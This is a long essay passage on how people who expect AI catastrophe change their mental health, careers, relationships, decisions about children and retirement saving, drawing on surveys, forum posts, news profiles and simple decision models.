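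Studies of nuclear fear in the 1980s had the same weakness, because they too measured people only once. Several found that teenagers who feared nuclear war were more distressed, although one researcher argued that worrying about it went with good mental health. In 2004 a Finnish team, Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues, published what they believed was the first study of the subject to follow people over time, *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders*.

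In the weeks before the Gulf War of January 1991, the researchers asked 1,518 teenagers how often they had feared nuclear war in the past four weeks. They also measured the teenagers' general tendency to feel anxious, their self-esteem and recent events in their lives, among other things. Just under half agreed to a follow-up. The researchers left out those who had already used mental health services, and in 1995 they assessed the remaining 626 with a standard questionnaire on common mental disorders.

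Of the teenagers who had not feared nuclear war in the four weeks before the first questionnaire, 24% passed the threshold for a likely disorder nearly five years later. The figure was 32% for those who had feared it less than once a week and 42% for those who had feared it at least weekly. After Poikolainen and colleagues adjusted for general anxiety and for a tendency to cope through behavior such as denial or blaming others, those with at least weekly fear still had roughly twice the odds of a disorder. The adjustment made little difference, so an anxious temperament, at least as they measured it, explains only a small part of the link. They found no sign that the link was stronger for some kinds of teenager than for others, though 626 people is a small sample for detecting such differences.

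General anxiety was the stronger predictor. Among the most anxious teenagers, 51% later passed the threshold, compared with 13% of the least anxious. Despite their paper's title, Poikolainen and colleagues conclude that fear of nuclear war may either help cause disorders or be an early sign of an underlying vulnerability.

Newer studies of nuclear fear have again measured people at only one point in time. *Fear of war and mental health in Germany* (Hajek, Kretzler and König, 2022) surveyed 3,091 adults in March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Greater fear of nuclear war was associated with higher odds of probable depression, and the association was about as strong for fear of conventional war. If the prospect of mass death were especially damaging, one might expect a stronger link for nuclear war. In *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)*,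 Czech university students with more nuclear fear also had higher depression and anxiety scores. Nearly a quarter had begun to prepare, for example by locating bomb shelters or stockpiling food.

These researchers all measured fear or worry, and none of their results depend on how probable people thought a catastrophe was. A Finnish teenager could have put the chance of nuclear war at 60% and rarely thought about it, or at 1% and thought about it every night. Frightened people later had more mental health problems, but this doesn't show that a high estimate makes people ill.

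The questionnaires about AI add little evidence on whether the belief itself is the cause. Participants in the 2024 study of existential anxiety answered its questions only once, so the results can't separate the anxiety AI added from the anxiety they already had.

### Severe cases

When someone who fears AI has a psychiatric crisis, attempts suicide or commits an act of violence, the case will attract far more attention than a survey. The fear may have contributed, but nobody can observe what the same person would have done without it.

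Court files and psychiatric assessments can at least show the order of events and what else was going on, such as earlier illness, drug use, isolation or the loss of a job. If the symptoms came before the fear, the fear didn't start the illness, though it may have made it worse. The subject of a delusion is also poor evidence of its cause, because people in psychosis often incorporate current events and new technology into their delusions.

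Some severe cases would occur even if fear of AI contributed nothing. In six studies that Satinsky and colleagues reviewed, between 2% and 12% of PhD students reported suicidal thoughts, over periods ranging from two weeks to a year. At those rates, a field of 1,100 people would include roughly 20 to 130 with such thoughts. Such thoughts very rarely end in death. Keloharju and colleagues found that suicide was much less common among Swedish PhD students than surveys of suicidal thinking might suggest. Suicidal thoughts are still a reason to get help at once, whatever caused them.

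Millions of Americans tell pollsters that AI is likely to end humanity, and almost none of them attack anyone over it, so the belief is not enough by itself to cause violence. It could still raise the risk for a few people. To find out, researchers would have to compare how often people with high estimates commit violence with how often otherwise similar people with lower estimates do.

### A study that could settle the question

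A better study would follow the same people for several years, starting before most of them had a firm view about AI. Every three months they would estimate the probability of a specified outcome by a specified date, give their AI timeline, and report how often they had thought about the danger. The last question is needed because people can agree with a high estimate without adopting it. They would also complete standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, and report their working hours, the length of their contract and how many of their friends work on AI.

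The study would need at least two comparison groups. Early-career academics in other fields would have insecure work without the belief. People with high estimates of AI risk and unrelated jobs, such as nurses or accountants, would hold the belief mostly without the community.

Suppose that over two years, people whose estimates rise sharply go from an average depression score of 5 to 8, while similar people whose estimates stay low go from 5 to 6. The researchers would attribute the extra two points to the change in belief, provided that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. They could check that assumption, as the Swedish researchers did, by seeing whether the two groups' scores had moved together before the estimates rose. They could also check whether estimates usually rose before symptoms did, which would make the belief the more likely cause, or after, which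 would make earlier anxiety more likely.

Sudden news could help show whether the belief itself causes distress. Rodriguez and Greenberg recorded their discussion of the survey in June 2026, three months before Jacob Coxon's resignation post. Surveying the same people again in October would have shown whether their distress had risen, although general alarm might have affected them even if their estimates hadn't changed.

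Researchers can't ethically assign people at random to believe that they will probably die, but they could randomise access to work on AI risk. Fellowship programmes turn away many capable applicants, so a programme could hold a lottery among applicants it rates about equally. Winners and losers would begin with similar beliefs and temperaments, so later differences between them would show the effects of the fellowship, including those of its workload and community.

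To detect a difference as small as the Swedish one (6.7% against 5.6%) in a single comparison, the study would need about 7,500 people in each group, several times the estimated number of people working in AI safety. Detecting a difference between 24% and 34% would take only about 320 per group. Repeated measurements and detailed symptom scores would reduce these numbers, but to detect a small effect, the study would still have to recruit most of its participants from outside AI safety.

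## How do plans for work, partners and children change?

Changes of plan are easier to document than changes of mood, because a resignation or a withdrawal from university has a date and the person can usually give a reason for it. That reason may be incomplete. Someone who was already tired of a degree or a marriage might cite AI risk because it seems a more respectable reason for leaving.

### Leaving university

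Alice Blair left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2024. "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI," she told *Forbes* for an August 2025 story that Landymore retells in *AGI In the Sky*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or surpasses people at most tasks. Blair went on to work with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. *No Fate But What We Make*, a blog post about the same story, also describes Adam Kaufman, who left his physics and computer science studies at Harvard for a full-time job at Redwood Research, where he works on preventing deceptive behaviour by AI systems.

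The blog post describes "a rare dropout wave" but names only these two. It also reports that half of Harvard's undergraduates think the risk of extinction from AI is as urgent as pandemics or nuclear war. If that is right, thousands of students hold this view, and nearly all of them have stayed enrolled.

In *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, Harvard alumnus Nikola Jurković made a different argument for leaving college. He reasoned that if AI will automate your career by the end of the decade, each year at college takes a year off a short career. His argument depends on a person's timeline and hardly at all on their risk estimate. It also assumes that a year of work without a degree is worth about as much as a year of work with one. That seems to have been true for Blair and Kaufman, who found employers that would take them without a degree, but a student who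 wanted to be a doctor would need one.

### Moving into AI safety

Around 2022, people on a forum answered the question *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?* One was moving from particle physics to alignment, partly out of altruism and partly because they didn't want to die or lose the people close to them. Another had begun looking for a way into the field because they expected AGI to kill their children or grandchildren. They worried that wanting their family to die of old age was a selfish motive.

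Other people in the thread kept their jobs. One had long planned to earn money, retire early and then do something useful for AI safety. Shorter timelines were a reason to skip to the last step, but the thought of having no savings made them anxious, and they had come to think that an ordinary job keeps a person grounded. Another wrote that they might have reorganised their whole life around AI safety if the technology had taken off a year or two earlier, but by the time it did, they were fully committed to something else.

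The most detailed answer came from a recently qualified doctor in India, who thought it more likely than not that they would be dead by their forties. The doctor had no talent for the mathematics involved and saw no way to affect the outcome. They reasoned that preparation would be useless if AI went badly and unnecessary if it went well, so they planned for the futures in between, in which AI develops slowly and puts people out of work for years. They ruled out any training longer than ten years, favoured specialities such as psychiatry, where patients want a human being, and hoped to become a citizen of a richer country within seven years.

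This reasoning explains how someone can expect to die young and still follow a fairly conventional career. A plan is worth making only for futures in which it makes a difference. The physicist thought they could help prevent the catastrophe, so they had a reason to change jobs. The doctor didn't think they could help and so had no such reason, even if the two agreed about the size of the risk.

We can't say how well most of these career changes turned out. People can tell whether they like the new job and whether it lasts, and jobs in AI safety often don't last. But they changed careers to make a catastrophe less likely, and it is much harder for them to tell whether they have done that.

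### Leaving AI companies

People who already work at an AI company have another reason to reconsider their jobs: they may be adding to the danger. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation post brought the subject to a mass audience, left the industry altogether. Amrith Ramkumar, a reporter at *The Wall Street Journal*, said in an interview carried by OPB that people probably listened to Coxon because he no longer had a stake in the business.

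Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon while continuing to lead a team at Anthropic, and people were more suspicious of him. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many saw his post as either a public relations blunder or a deliberate use of fear as marketing, weeks before a share offering that could value the company at $2 trillion. People who resign are harder to accuse of marketing, but they lose any influence they had over what the company does next.

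Some people who resign gain influence elsewhere, though few will find as many readers as Daniel Kokotajlo. He joined OpenAI in 2022 and resigned in 2024 over its handling of safety. In 2025 he published *AI 2027*, the scenario that left one mother in tears. Rob Price interviewed him that year for a *Business Insider* report on people whose expectations about AI had changed how they live. The Chinese blog 不懂经 republished a translation of the report in *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (2026).

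In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, called on safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies. Their departure would remove the employees most likely to find a fault or object to a release, but if they stay, their work may make a company's products safe enough to sell and its part in the AI race look responsible. Two people who both put the risk at 30% can disagree about whether to leave, so a resignation is at least as much evidence of someone's opinion of their employer as of their risk estimate.

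### Partners

Price interviewed a young AI researcher who asked to be called Henry and who works at a small safety laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Holistic News' *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear?*, he sees about a 50% chance that AI will threaten all of humanity within the next few years. Henry has sworn off dating to devote himself fully to his work. He also gives a third of his income to AI safety organisations and is building a shelter in case they fail. He told Price that many people will look back on these years and wonder why they didn't quit their jobs and try to do something that mattered while they still could.

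Henry gave up relationships to save time. Holly Elmore's marriage ended partly because she and her husband, Ronny Fernandez, disagreed about tactics. When Price spoke to her, Elmore was executive director of the protest group PauseAI and believed that organising the public against the big AI companies was the only workable approach. Fernandez, who managed a conference venue in Berkeley popular with people worried about AI, didn't support this. He told Price that shaming people and dividing them into insiders and outsiders has a poor record of changing policy. But he too thinks there is a good chance that AI smarter than humans will kill nearly everyone, or do something worse, within a few decades.

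Both say that the disagreement contributed to the divorce. Elmore added that the couple had many other problems and that she perhaps should never have married him. She found that she couldn't both stay in the marriage and continue her work at PauseAI, and she liked how clear the cause had made her priorities. The couple's agreement about the level of risk did not save the marriage and may have made the dispute worse. It is hard to treat your husband's belief that your methods will backfire as a difference of taste when you think everyone's life is at stake.

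The belief has also led some people to pursue relationships. One contributor to the forum thread on timelines had broken up with a partner of about ten years in 2021. In 2022, the contributor decided there was a decent chance they would be dead within a decade and that they had to act soon on anything they wanted to do. The couple got back together that year. Another person, who used to be very inhibited, asked out the people they had a crush on and reported that it had worked out well. Other events, such as a health scare or a fortieth birthday, might have prompted both people to do the same.

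Some people change their romantic plans because of how they expect AI to affect the job market. Apoorva Srinivasan, a data scientist in Los Angeles, used to be drawn to clever men. After a long relationship ended in 2024, she noticed that charm, social skills and looks now mattered more to her, because AI was taking over so much intellectual work.

### Putting off a child

A parent answering questions on an effective altruism forum wrote that their AI timeline had shortened sharply in 2020. They had put plans for a second child on hold indefinitely, although both parents really wanted another and could already have had one. The parent was spending two thirds of their time in San Francisco while their wife and child lived in Boston. In 2019, when they still expected thirty more years, they would probably have settled in Boston even if their work suffered somewhat.

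A very similar answer, possibly by the same person, appears in another forum discussion, *Is the AI timeline too short to have children*. This parent had no second child because they had raised their estimate of the chance that advanced AI would arrive by 2040 from 30% to more than 70%. They thought a lot depended on whether someone was working to reduce the risk and whether a child would get in the way, as they thought it would in their case.

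A commenter on *AI practical advice for the worried* wasn't going to have children because they wouldn't want a child of theirs to die early. The commenter said the decision had nothing to do with a career or with contributing to alignment. The parent might have had a second child if someone else could have taken over the work, but only a lower estimate of AI risk, or a different view about having children who might die early, would have changed the commenter's mind.

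By September 2026, some parents outside these forums shared the fear. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes Molly Kinder, a 46-year-old mother of three in Washington, who had just dropped her children at school when she stopped in the street as she scrolled through posts by AI insiders warning of extinction. Kinder runs an organisation concerned with AI's effect on jobs and already knew the technology could disrupt society, but she said she "immediately reacted to it as a mother". She cleared her schedule. Parents like her have already started families, so the belief can change how they spend time with their children but not whether they have them.

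These stories don't show how common such decisions are, and the Yahoo/YouGov poll includes no count of changed plans. Even in a survey about family plans, the effect of AI would be hard to isolate. Oliver (2026), in *Maybe Baby*, describes a couple who would be happy never to have grandchildren and would understand if their children thought it cruel to have any. Their reasons were war, pandemics, climate change, AI and the price of housing. Oliver has heard similar lists from people in their twenties and thirties, and when he asks further, they sometimes mention something more personal, such as an unhappy childhood. If the couple's children ticked "AI" on a questionnaire, they would be counted as having changed their plans because of it, though they might have made the same decision without it.

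### Having children anyway

Some of the most pessimistic people still have children or plan to. One contributor to *Is the AI timeline too short to have children* had spent about four years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff were among the gloomiest forecasters, and was expecting a child that year. The contributor offered this as proof of their sincerity. The Indian doctor also intended to marry and have children, while accepting that the children probably wouldn't live past childhood.

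Julia Wise, a mother of three in Boston and a member of the effective altruism community, is a better-known but less clear example. In *Raising children on the eve of AI* (Wise, 2024), she wrote that things were about to change and that she didn't know whether they would get "a lot darker or a lot brighter". She gave no probability. Wallace (2025) profiled the family in *The Techno Optimist's Guide to Future-Proofing Your Child* in the autumn of 2025, when the children were 4, 9 and 11, so all three were born before Wise published her essay. She was defending a decision she had already made and couldn't regret without wishing her children away. Wallace found that by 2025 Wise and her husband had grown more concerned about how the children would fare.

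Wise did change how she raises her children. She tries to live as if life might be short, with more hugs and more travel, even when it means missing school. The family got kittens. The children still go to school, because the pandemic convinced her that they wouldn't be happier at home. In *Personal AI Planning*, her husband, Jeff Kaufman, expects that AI could bring serious changes within two to five years. He takes this into account in his work on detecting new pathogens but mostly ignores it at home. He books performances at dances a year or more ahead and is raising his children for what he calls "the world of the recent past". He admits that this makes no sense when looked at one way.

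Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, takes seriously the possibility that AI will kill everyone, but advises people to keep living a normal life and avoid drastic changes they can't undo. He argues that this is better for them psychologically, keeps up their friendships and professional ties, and leaves them prepared if the future turns out to be ordinary. He also considers children worth having across a wide range of possible futures.

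### Is a short life worth starting?

The person who began the discussion about timelines and children had always wanted a family, but was now distressed by the thought that the joy of childhood depends on hope for the future. They feared that if there was no future, their children's happiness would be "fundamentally false and devoid of meaning".

Most of the parents who replied thought this was wrong about children. One remembered being happy as a child because of books and games, without thinking about the future. The former institute employee called the idea extremely wrong and was offended on behalf of young children, because it implies that their daily lives are less real than an adult's. A young child hasn't given up anything for later, unlike an adult who might feel cheated after giving up a career for a future that never came.

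Wise makes the case for having children. She thinks it is better for someone to have a reasonably happy life cut short than never to be born. Most children seem to her to enjoy life from about the age of one, so she thinks even five, ten or twenty more years would be well worth it for her own. She concedes that there is little good data on children's happiness. Her older children told her they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer.

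A parent in another discussion, *Would you have a baby in 2024*, got the same answer from children aged nine and seven. These may be Wise's two eldest, whose ages match. Either way, the answers are not strong evidence, because nearly every happy child is glad to exist and Wise says hers don't really grasp anything worse than the pandemic they have lived through.

One could agree that a ten-year-old's life is good and still deny that this is a reason to create it, since a child who is never conceived misses nothing. A child who dies at ten loses perhaps seventy years, so on this view the early death counts against having the child. But every life contains losses and ends in death, so the same reasoning would have counted against having children in 1960. One contributor to *Would you have a baby in 2024* accepts that conclusion, and had argued since 2012 that people should wait until they better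 understand what existence can offer. Most people who worry about AI don't object to parenthood in general, so they need to explain why a life of eighty years is long enough to justify having a child when a life of ten years is not.

Several people compare the present with the past, when about half of all children died before adulthood. Parents had children anyway, and few of us think they were wrong to. A commenter on the essay *Mourning a life without AI* replied that those parents still expected their children to grow up and have families of their own, though this overstates the odds for any one child. Someone else made the better objection that smallpox might kill one child and spare the others, whereas AI would kill them all at once. A mother in 1750 with six children could be fairly confident that some would survive her. A parent who gives AI a 50% chance of killing everyone faces a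 50% chance of losing every child, which is far higher than the mother's risk of losing all six, even though the risk to each child may be the same.

The argument for short lives also assumes that death is the worst outcome. Wise acknowledges this. She hasn't worked out what she thinks about futures in which people survive in misery, and she advises anyone who is undecided to think about them more than she has. The Indian doctor expects a quick and mostly painless end, because an AI would have nothing to gain from torturing people. If the doctor is wrong, a longer life could be worse for the child than a short one.

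The child's life might also go extremely well. One parent doesn't expect their daughter ever to have a job, but thinks she has a very satisfying life in more than half of the futures that seem possible, partly because she won't have one. The person who asked about having a baby in 2024 had been struck that Eliezer Yudkowsky wondered whether the last human who would grow up to be employable at intellectual work had already been born. Someone replied that parents have always faced the possibility that a child won't be able to do such work, because some children have intellectual disabilities. In the replier's view, parents who would love that child are ready for a world in which AI is cleverer than everybody's children.

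### What the parents stand to lose

One contributor called having a child "basically a freeroll", a bet that can't lose, because the child is a blessing if AI goes well and the decision won't have mattered if everyone dies quickly. Others objected that parents have to live through the time before the catastrophe, that fearing for a child is much worse than fearing for oneself, and that it might matter to the child that they are going to die.

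Timing also matters for the parents, because the exhausting part of raising a child comes first and many of the rewards come later. Even the former institute employee, who had argued fiercely for having children, thought that someone who expected disaster in two years had a good reason not to spend those years pregnant or with an infant. A mother expecting her second child had reasoned similarly before her first was born, assuming that a baby wouldn't be worth it if the world ended within a few years. A month after the birth, she suddenly and deeply felt that it would have been worth it even if the world ended the next day. She couldn't have known beforehand that she would feel this way, and another new parent, a month into sleepless nights, might feel the opposite.

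For people who work on AI risk, a child also takes time away from the work. Wise thinks it is legitimate to put either family or work first. She doubts that parenthood makes people more productive, especially mothers, but thinks it would be corrosive if forgoing children became a way to show dedication to the cause.

Waiting to have children also has risks. One parent asked the person who had started the discussion how they would feel if they avoided having children out of fear of AI and no catastrophe came. Someone who is 28 might feel foolish for a while and then start a family, but someone who is 45 may have lost the chance for good.

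### Decisions that can be undone

The table makes the same comparison using invented numbers. Suppose a student has two years of her degree left and is thinking of leaving to work on AI safety. Her university will take her back if she changes her mind. For each future, the table shows how much she would lose with each choice, by her own standards, compared with the better one. The numbers leave out any good her work might do for other people.

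| | Her fear is right: catastrophe within ten years | Her fear is wrong: no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the degree | 0 | 3 (graduates a few years late) |
| Stays | 6 (spends two of her last years on coursework) | 0 |

If she puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, she loses an average of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points by leaving and 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 by staying, so she should stay. At 40%, she loses 1.8 by leaving and 2.4 by staying, so she should leave. Her estimate changes the answer, but a wrong estimate matters little because the worse choice loses her only about a point more. If the university would never take her back, the 3-point loss from leaving might become 24 points, and she should then stay at either estimate.

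Now suppose a woman of 41 wants a child. If she puts it off for several years, she will probably never have one.

| | Her fear is right: catastrophe within ten years | Her fear is wrong: no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Puts off the child | 0 | 60 (never has the child she wanted) |
| Has the child now | 30 (years of dread, and the child dies young) | 0 |

If she puts the risk at 20%, she loses 48 points on average by putting off the child and 6 by having it. At 40%, she loses 36 and 12. Having the child is the better choice at both estimates, and waiting becomes better only if she puts the risk above two thirds.

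If she were 30 instead, she might lose only 3 points by waiting three years in a future without a catastrophe, because she could still have the child afterwards. Suppose also that by then she would know which future she was in. At an estimate of 20%, her expected loss would be 2.4 points from waiting and 6 from having the child now. At 40%, it would be 1.8 and 12. She should wait at both estimates, and at any above about 9%, because she can reverse the delay. It is generous to assume that she will know by then, however. If she learns nothing, she will face the same choice at 33 with less time left.

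The most disputed figure in the tables is the 30 for a child who dies young. Wise might replace it with zero or even count the short life as a gain, and then no risk estimate, however high, would favour waiting for the child's sake. The commenter who won't have children because they might die early might put it at 200. The tipping point at 41 would then be 23%, so someone wavering between 20% and 40% would have good reason to think harder about their estimate. For most people, though, deciding how to value a short life would do more to settle the question than refining their forecast.

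It would probably also be easier to learn the practical facts about a decision than to refine an estimate of AI risk. *Maybe AI risk shouldn't affect your life plan all that much* argues that people should heavily discount speculation about the course of technology, since even carefully registered medical trials often fail to replicate. This suggests that few people can tell whether their own estimate should be 20% or 40%. It doesn't show that the risk is low, because an unreliable forecast can be too low as well as too high. The student can find out in an afternoon whether her university readmits people who leave. A fertility specialist can tell the 41-year-old more about her chances than any forecaster can tell her about AI, though the specialist can't promise her anything.

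Mowshowitz's advice to avoid drastic and irreversible changes works better for a degree than for a child. Having a child is irreversible at any age. A couple aged 30 can usually keep both options open by waiting a little, but at 41 a decision to wait may be final too, and calling either choice the normal plan doesn't make it safer. Freezing eggs can extend the time available to have a child, though it doesn't guarantee a birth. Aella, a sex researcher in the Bay Area who expects AI to kill everyone, told Price that she was freezing as many eggs as she could, for fun.

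A delay can also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Each year of waiting seems harmless, and if the news about AI stays frightening, there will always be a reason to wait another. A couple who were 35 when they postponed having a second child in 2020 would be 41 now. They would have done better to agree at the start on an age at which they would decide.

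## Does it make sense to stop saving?

People can adjust their saving in proportion to their risk estimate, for example by paying a third less into a pension. They can't do this with most big decisions in life, such as whether to have a child. Some of the best-known people with high estimates have stopped saving altogether.

### People who have stopped

Wong (2025) reported in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, published in *The Atlantic* that August, that Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wasn't saving for retirement because he didn't expect the world to be around. In October 2026, Soares told the magazine's chief executive that he still had a 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, from his time at Google, but hadn't contributed to it for a decade. He apparently puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next ten years above 50%, according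 to Wilkins (2026) in *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement*.

Soares doesn't think extinction is inevitable. "I think we could absolutely still stop this race", he said in the same interview, as quoted in TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026). If he and his allies stop it, he will probably grow old and need retirement savings.

Other people have stopped because they expect money to matter less. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast that he no longer saves for retirement. According to Holistic News, he finds it hard to imagine the money sitting in an account until he is 60, when he thinks everything will look completely different. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave Wong both reasons. He expects everything to be automated by the time he could draw on a pension, if people are still around.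 Daniel Kokotajlo, who published *AI 2027*, has also cut his saving.

Expecting either extinction or abundance weakens the case for saving for retirement, but the two affect other plans differently. One writer, who thinks human-level AI will more likely than not arrive before 2030, tells people in their thirties or younger that they will usually do better to spend a dollar today than after 2050. If AI goes well, everyone will be so rich that an extra dollar adds little, and if it goes badly, they may be dead. The same writer advises them to stay off motorcycles, because medicine may soon let people live far longer and they would lose more years of life in a fatal crash. Someone who expected only extinction would have less reason to avoid motorcycles.

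The safety researcher in London said his colleagues, who all paid the minimum into their pensions, doubted they would need the money. He didn't say whether they expected to be dead or to be wealthy by the time they retired. They were still choosing to save something, since British employees can usually opt out of a workplace pension entirely.

In early 2024, after Google released Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI showed its video generator, Sora, an Australian forum user came to regret every dollar in their retirement fund. Their best guess for when advanced AI would arrive had moved only a little, but they had stopped believing it might take much longer. For someone decades from retirement, that small chance of a long delay may be the main reason to have a pension.

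### People who still save

Others in the same discussion, including some who work on catastrophic risks, said they still paid into their pensions. One suggested that people who do this work could think of a pension as a performance bonus, because they will collect it only if the catastrophe doesn't happen.

A forum user called Yanni asked people who expected human-level AI soon what they had changed besides their careers and donations, and suggested giving up retirement saving as an example. One person who replied had dropped everything in 2021 and moved across the Pacific to join Anthropic, but advised against giving up saving. They said AI might take longer than expected for technical or political reasons, and that even someone wrong only about the timing "could have a remarkably bad time". They recalled that many researchers at RAND, an American defence think tank, had chosen not to save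 for retirement during part of the Cold War. Those who lived to retire would have needed the money.

Another person in the thread had assumed since 2015 that AI far beyond human ability would arrive by 2030. They spend as little as possible so they need less income and can keep working on their own research. Expecting such AI soon can therefore make someone more frugal, if they want to finish something first.

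Some people save more because of AI. Haroon Choudery, a former data analyst at Facebook, thinks he has only a few years to build wealth for himself and his children before AI makes work like his irrelevant. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who is sceptical of the more sensational predictions, has raised his savings slightly. Holistic News describes both men's choices as responses to AI, but either choice would make sense without a high estimate of extinction risk.

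### Shelters

Henry, the young researcher who gave up dating for his work, is spending money on a shelter against engineered diseases. It uses cheap materials and will cost less than $10,000 with supplies, according to a digest of Business Insider's *Get hot, do drugs, build a bunker*. He plans to fit it with air filters and stock three years' worth of food.

People who don't want to build their own shelter can buy one. Ulrik Horn's start-up, Fønix, offers shelters for $39,000 and planned to ship the first in 2026. Horn expects that within five to ten years AI will be able to create "mirror life", organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary living things and which our immune systems might not recognise. James Norris, another entrepreneur, has built a sanctuary at an undisclosed place in Southeast Asia and helps clients set up their own. Both men earn money from people's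 fear of the dangers they describe, though they may still be sincere.

The idea has also come up at OpenAI, where Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, talked in 2023 of a bunker for the company's researchers. A colleague who was present described him as one of a group who believe that building human-level AI will bring about "a rapture" (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025).

A shelter is useful only in a catastrophe that some people survive. It would not help Soares if he is right that a self-sufficient AI would remove whatever stood in its way. But a small chance of survival can justify a fairly large expense. American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million. By that standard, a $39,000 shelter is worth buying for one person if it has about a 0.4% chance of saving their life. It would save the buyer only if they got inside before being infected, the filters worked for months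 or years, and the world outside was tolerable afterward, and nobody has good evidence on how likely all of that is.

### How much less to save

A simple economic model gives a rough answer for pensions. Suppose a woman's life has two periods, work and retirement. She earns $100 in the first and nothing in the second, so she lives on her savings in retirement. She cares about the two periods equally, and her savings earn no interest.

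Suppose also that her wellbeing rises with the logarithm of her spending. Every doubling of her spending then adds the same amount of wellbeing, whether she goes from $20 to $40 or from $40 to $80, and an extra dollar is worth half as much to her when she already spends twice as much.

Let *s* be the share of her income that she saves and *m* the chance that her savings will matter, meaning that she is alive in retirement and needs the money. She chooses *s* to make this sum as large as possible:

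ln(1 − *s*) + *m* × ln(*s*)

The first term is her wellbeing now, while she spends what she doesn't save. The second is her wellbeing in retirement, multiplied by the chance that she will have a retirement in which money matters. If she dies early, her savings make no difference to her, so the calculation leaves out that future.

Saving a little more costs her 1/(1 − *s*) in wellbeing now and brings an expected *m*/*s* later. If the gain is larger than the cost, she should save more, and if it is smaller, she should save less. She has the balance right when the two are equal:

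*m*/*s* = 1/(1 − *s*)

Multiplying both sides by *s*(1 − *s*) gives *m*(1 − *s*) = *s*, so:

*s* = *m*/(1 + *m*)

| Chance that savings will matter (*m*) | Share of income saved | Cut in saving compared with *m* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | none |
| 0.8 | 44% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 82% |

Hardly anyone saves half of their income. The figure is so high because, in the model, her retirement lasts as long as her working life and she has no other income, so the last column is a better guide than the middle one.

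If she thinks there is a 50% chance of catastrophe, she should save a third less, spending $67 while working and keeping $33 for retirement. She will be spending half as much in retirement, so an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to her then, which exactly offsets the 50% chance that she won't be there to spend it. If she saved nothing, she would, by her own estimate, have a 50% chance of reaching retirement destitute.

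A risk estimate of 10%, the lowest that counts as high here, makes very little difference. With *m* at 0.9, she saves 47% of her income instead of 50%. Only the risk of a catastrophe before she would spend the money matters, so a woman of 60 who puts the risk at 50% by 2100 has less reason to cut back than a woman of 25 with the same estimate.

The chance that savings will matter also falls if AI might make everyone rich. Suppose she sees a 30% chance of catastrophe and a 30% chance of abundance that makes her savings unnecessary. That leaves *m* at 0.4, and she should save 0.4/1.4, or 29%. An optimist who saw no risk of catastrophe and a 60% chance of abundance would also save 29%, so we can't infer someone's risk estimate from how much they save.

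### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out any other income in old age, which makes stopping look less reasonable than it may be. Suppose the state will pay her a pension of $30. If she is sure she will need her savings, she should split the $130 total equally and spend $65 in each period, which means saving $35. At even odds, she should again spend half as much in retirement as she does now, or $87 now and $43 later. The pension covers $30 of the $43, so she needs to save only $13, over 60% less than when she was sure. Once *m* falls to 0.3, she should save nothing.

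Soares may be in this position. He puts the chance of extinction above 50% and has an old retirement account. If he also expects that AI might make people rich, his *m* could be well below a half, and stopping could be consistent with his beliefs. Stopping would be much harder to justify for someone with the same old-age income who puts the risk at 20% and thinks AI is unlikely to make people rich.

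In this model, higher investment returns don't change how much she should save. If AI made her savings grow tenfold, her wellbeing in retirement would rise by the same amount whether she had saved $10 or $40, so she would have no reason to save more or less. This result depends on the model's logarithmic assumption, which some people think is wrong for AI. In reply to the essay that recommended spending now, one reader said that $1,000 invested today might become $1 million by 2040, and that a person's wealth when growth takes off might fix their share of the universe's resources for millions of years. The essay's writer thought this very unlikely, because it would require a society so unequal that most people were shut out for good, yet so respectful of property that small investors kept their share.

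Maresca (2025) models an economy in which wealth has strategic value once AI arrives. Households save even when returns are poor, because they don't want to be left behind by richer ones. Anyone who finds this scenario likely has a reason to save more because of AI.

Job loss is a more ordinary reason to keep saving. AI could end someone's career at 40 while rent and food still cost money, and they would then need savings long before retirement. Catastrophe is also less likely to happen before they need that money. If a person puts the risk at 50% over thirty years and assumes it is the same each year, the risk over the next three years is only about 7%. *m* is therefore 0.93 for money they may need within three years, compared with 0.5 for money they will need in thirty. High estimates are a much better reason to pay less into a pension than to go without an emergency fund.

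People can sometimes use the same money for both purposes. Jeff Kaufman, Julia Wise's husband, argues that retirement accounts still usually make sense for Americans because the money is easier to withdraw early than it sounds. People pay into a Roth 401(k) with money that has already been taxed, and if their employer allows it, they can move these contributions to another account and withdraw them without further tax. Savers can also arrange regular payments before the usual age of 59½, or take money out early in an emergency and pay the tax. American law also protects retirement savings from many creditors, and means tests usually don't count them.

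This removes one objection to saving in a pension, though it doesn't settle how much to save. It applies much less to the Australian with regrets, who generally can't withdraw from the fund before age 60.

### Saving and the fear of nuclear war

Cold War data offer some evidence on whether people save less when they fear a catastrophe. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was 50% or more. By 1989 the figure had fallen to 29%.

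In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, the economist Slemrod (1986) proposed that this fear had affected US saving since the Second World War. A greater threat shortens the future people expect, so they should be less willing to put off spending. He added measures of the threat to a standard statistical model of saving. One was the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* thinks the world is to disaster.

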